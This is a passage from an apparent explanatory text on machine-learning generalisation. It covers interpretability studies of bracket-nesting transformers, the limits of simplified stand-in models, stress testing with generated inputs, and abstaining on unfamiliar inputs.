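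They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the strings, as the nesting rule requires, but only three rejected them all.

Another 18 networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had planned. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this rule. The networks can't have relied on it for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

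### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

An attention head is a component that gives each symbol in the string a weight. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected a network with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

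Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected most of the 1,000 test strings. The method found such a head in 68% of the networks that rejected most of the strings.

They also measured how well several predictors identified the nesting networks among the held-out networks. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Training settings seen before | Training settings not seen before |
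|---|---|---|
| Qualifying attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already tested similar networks would therefore do better to look up the training settings than to study the attention patterns. The patterns were more useful for networks with new settings, where the settings predicted almost nothing.

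The presence of these heads was a sign that a network followed the nesting rule, but the heads did not always cause that behaviour. When the researchers disabled attention patterns by giving all symbols equal weight, the nesting behaviour weakened in networks with one type of qualifying head, as expected, but strengthened in networks with the other, more common type. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by an average of just 0.6%, and the size of the fall correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A component can therefore seem unimportant in ordinary tests but strongly affect behaviour on unusual inputs.

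A second experiment gave weaker results. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Some models had an attention head that picked out the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of these followed the main-auxiliary rule. But the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models followed that rule, so checking for the head was only slightly more accurate than guessing the majority rule for every model.

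The bracket experiment shows that inspecting a network's internals can sometimes predict behaviour that accuracy cannot. But this was an easy case, because the researchers knew both rules in advance and what a trace of nesting might look like. Anyone who suspects the counting rule can test the network on "())(". Inspection would be more useful if it revealed rules that nobody had thought of, but the researchers discovered the first-bracket rule from the networks' outputs.

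### Simplified networks that stop matching

Large networks are too complicated to inspect directly, so researchers usually simplify them first. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

In their first task, small transformers predicted the matching closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in these networks computes its weights by comparing lists of 32 numbers that represent the symbols. The researchers compressed each list to the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified networks made the same predictions as the originals on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On new patterns, the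 originals were still almost always right, but the simplified versions often disagreed with them.

The dimensions kept after compression mainly recorded whether a bracket was at an odd or an even depth. That was enough for the familiar strings, which were short, but new patterns required the exact depth. This kind of compression first discards the information that accounts for little of the variation in familiar data, even though that information can be essential for other inputs.

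Someone who studied the simplified networks would have underestimated the originals. Another simplification, which gave all of a head's weight to the highest-scoring symbol, led to the opposite mistake. Networks simplified this way matched the originals well on new patterns, but did slightly better than them on strings nested more than ten deep, where the originals were right about 75% of the time.

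In the second task, which was closer to practical use, Friedman and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower for the unfamiliar languages. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. When they compressed it from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

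Some changes caused little or no gap. Agreement was no worse on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code. On a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, using a verb in new combinations caused no visible gap, and longer sequences caused only a small one. The gaps were largest where a prediction required one precise piece of information from far back in the text, and smallest where the nearby characters gave several clues.

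Surrogates for tabular models have the same weakness, since MAGIX's rules lost much of their fidelity on artificially altered cases. Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole network at once might well produce larger gaps.

### Stand-ins for current language models

Researchers now study large language models through much more complex stand-ins. One method replaces some of a model's layers with a separately trained network whose parts are easier to label, then traces how those parts influence one another for a given prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this research, lists the reliability of such stand-ins as an open problem.

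Two networks can produce the same outputs by different calculations, so a stand-in may lack mechanisms that the original has, or have extra ones. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search a stand-in for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, the result supports a conclusion only about the stand-in. They recommend stating how much of the model a search covered, instead of reporting that no such mechanism exists.

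According to the survey, a circuit within a network typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. The unexplained part may include backup routes and the handling of unusual cases. Tools built on such findings can also fail without warning. For example, a method that steers a model away from toxic language on a test set may stop working on new slang.

Even careful explanations of tiny networks have needed correction. The survey describes networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team explained how the networks worked, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

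Barez and colleagues suggest two remedies. Researchers could swap internal values between inputs and check that the stand-in and the original respond in the same way. They could also try to prove a limit on how much the two calculations can differ, which would resemble the uniform fidelity that Wei and colleagues wanted for surrogates. Nobody has such a proof for large language models.

### Stress tests

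Running the model itself on unusual inputs is often simpler. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which work on both readable and opaque models. A stratified test measures performance separately for each group, such as each skin type in a set of skin photographs. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

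A contrastive test could find the loan tree's exception if the tester thought to vary the number of credit accounts that refused applicants have. The tester wouldn't need to find a real applicant with thirty accounts.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) presents a plot with one line per case, showing how the model's output changes as a single feature varies. A dot on each line marks the feature's real value for that case. Stretches where the lines have no dots show how the model extrapolates.

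### Generating inputs with a chosen confidence

A tester can also choose the output and search for inputs that produce it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, present a program that generates inputs for which a classifier has a chosen confidence c. The user supplies a distribution p(x), which describes how likely each input is, and the program draws inputs in proportion to

p(x) × e^(−(f(x) − c)² / 2σ²)

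where f(x) is the classifier's confidence. The first factor favours realistic inputs, and the second favours inputs with a confidence near c. The width σ sets how near it has to be, and the experiments used 0.05.

The width matters a lot for rare faults. Suppose a tester asks for applicants for whom the loan tree predicts repayment with 100% confidence. Only leaf E has that confidence, but leaf C has 93% and is 12,000 times as common. With a width of 0.05, about 1 in 4,500 generated applicants would come from leaf E. With a width of 0.01, practically all would. But a narrow width makes suitable inputs harder to find, because almost everything the program tries first scores close to zero.

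One of the neural networks Booth and colleagues tested had learned to describe computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. Their program generated a scene without spheres that the network was 97.1% confident contained one. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, the confidence dropped to 0.1%. They then replaced the cubes with cones, which the network had never seen, and it confidently counted cones as cubes. The network was only about 60% accurate to begin with, so the number of errors is less surprising than how confident it was in them.

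Generated inputs revealed problems that the test sets did not. The scene network made no confident mistakes about scenes with two cylinders on its 15,000 test images, but the program generated images on which it did. Another network made 84 apparent errors with high confidence on a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, but 60 of those digits were mislabelled.

The researchers also compared two classifiers trained on house numbers, one of which had been adapted to handwritten digits using unlabelled images. The adapted classifier was more accurate on handwritten digits overall (71% against 61%). The researchers then generated images on which each classifier was highly confident and labelled 100 by hand. On these, the adapted classifier was right less often (72% against 80%). A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the classifier whose high confidence was less reliable.

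### Deciding what the answer should be

Testing a model on a strange input requires a correct answer to compare with, and sometimes there isn't one. The death rate of 90-year-old patients is a fact that the hospital can find by collecting records. But the training data don't determine the label of "())(", which depends on what the developer wants the network to do. The networks that counted brackets were wrong only because the researchers chose to score them by the nesting rule. For a cone, every label available to the scene network is wrong, so the best response would be low confidence in all of them.

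Experts who say what a model should output for unusual inputs may be extrapolating too. A loan officer who has never seen an applicant with thirty accounts has an opinion about how to treat one that isn't based on experience. Experts can more safely say that an output needs justification than what it should be.

The tester must also separate unlikely inputs from impossible ones. For this, Booth and colleagues use the input distribution p(x), which they wrote by hand for the scenes and learned from data for digits and clothing. A distribution learned from past data gives low probability to anything that was rare in that data, so it tends to leave out the inputs that ordinary tests also miss. A handwritten distribution can include them, but only if somebody thinks of them, as the researchers did when they added cones to the scenes.

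### Shifts that nobody listed

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation among their 50 image classifiers between accuracy on one kind of damaged image and accuracy on another, so a network that is accurate on blurred images may do badly on low-contrast ones.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason why no standard list of tests is enough. In a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, for every trained network, some small shift of the inputs can triple its error while barely affecting other, equally accurate networks. The direction of that shift depends on random choices made during training, so a list drawn up in advance would usually not include it. They calculated the harmful shift from the network's weights.

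A worst-case search over a stated set of inputs does not need a list, but only if the set includes the inputs that matter and the model is simple enough to search. Booth and colleagues warn that, as with software, sampled tests that find no failures do not prove that there are none, and that a clean result may lead people to trust a model too much.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A system might avoid these problems by declining to predict for unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, much as Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed for rare combinations of features. This works well for the 90-year-old, because a single check shows that the age is outside the range of the records. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a boosted-tree weather model that similarly flags a forecast as potentially unreliable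 if the most important feature is outside its training range, which happened for about 0.5% of the data.

Checking whether each feature falls within the range of the training data misses unfamiliar combinations of features. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom all the Hispanic patients were under 50. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass separate checks on age and ethnicity. The paper proposes that models automatically record when they extrapolate in this sense.

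A stricter check rejects more ordinary cases. With 1,000 past cases and 30 independent continuous features, about 6% of new cases from the same source will fall outside the past range on at least one feature by chance. Also checking combinations of features would reject many more, and according to the paper, models often have to extrapolate in practice.

Some methods try to judge which extrapolations are safe. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) calculates limits on what the true value could be outside the data, then scores each input by whether the likely error is smaller than the ordinary noise. The limits depend on assumptions about how the relationship continues, and the data cannot confirm those assumptions.

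Another option is to train several models and refuse to predict where they disagree. The four risk models roughly agree up to age 60, but their predictions range from 9% to 28% at age 90, which is a clear warning. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on 25% of ordinary test images and 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But agreement can mislead, as with the 61 one-layer networks that counted brackets, which all gave the same answer to every string that broke the nesting rule.

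Refusal also depends on recognising that an input is unfamiliar. The string "())(" has ordinary length and symbols, so only someone who already has the nesting rule in mind would call it unusual. An applicant with thirty credit accounts is within the range of the loan data, because five past borrowers had that many. Pneumonia patients with asthma were common in the hospital records, so a system that refused every unfamiliar patient would still have predicted a low risk for them.
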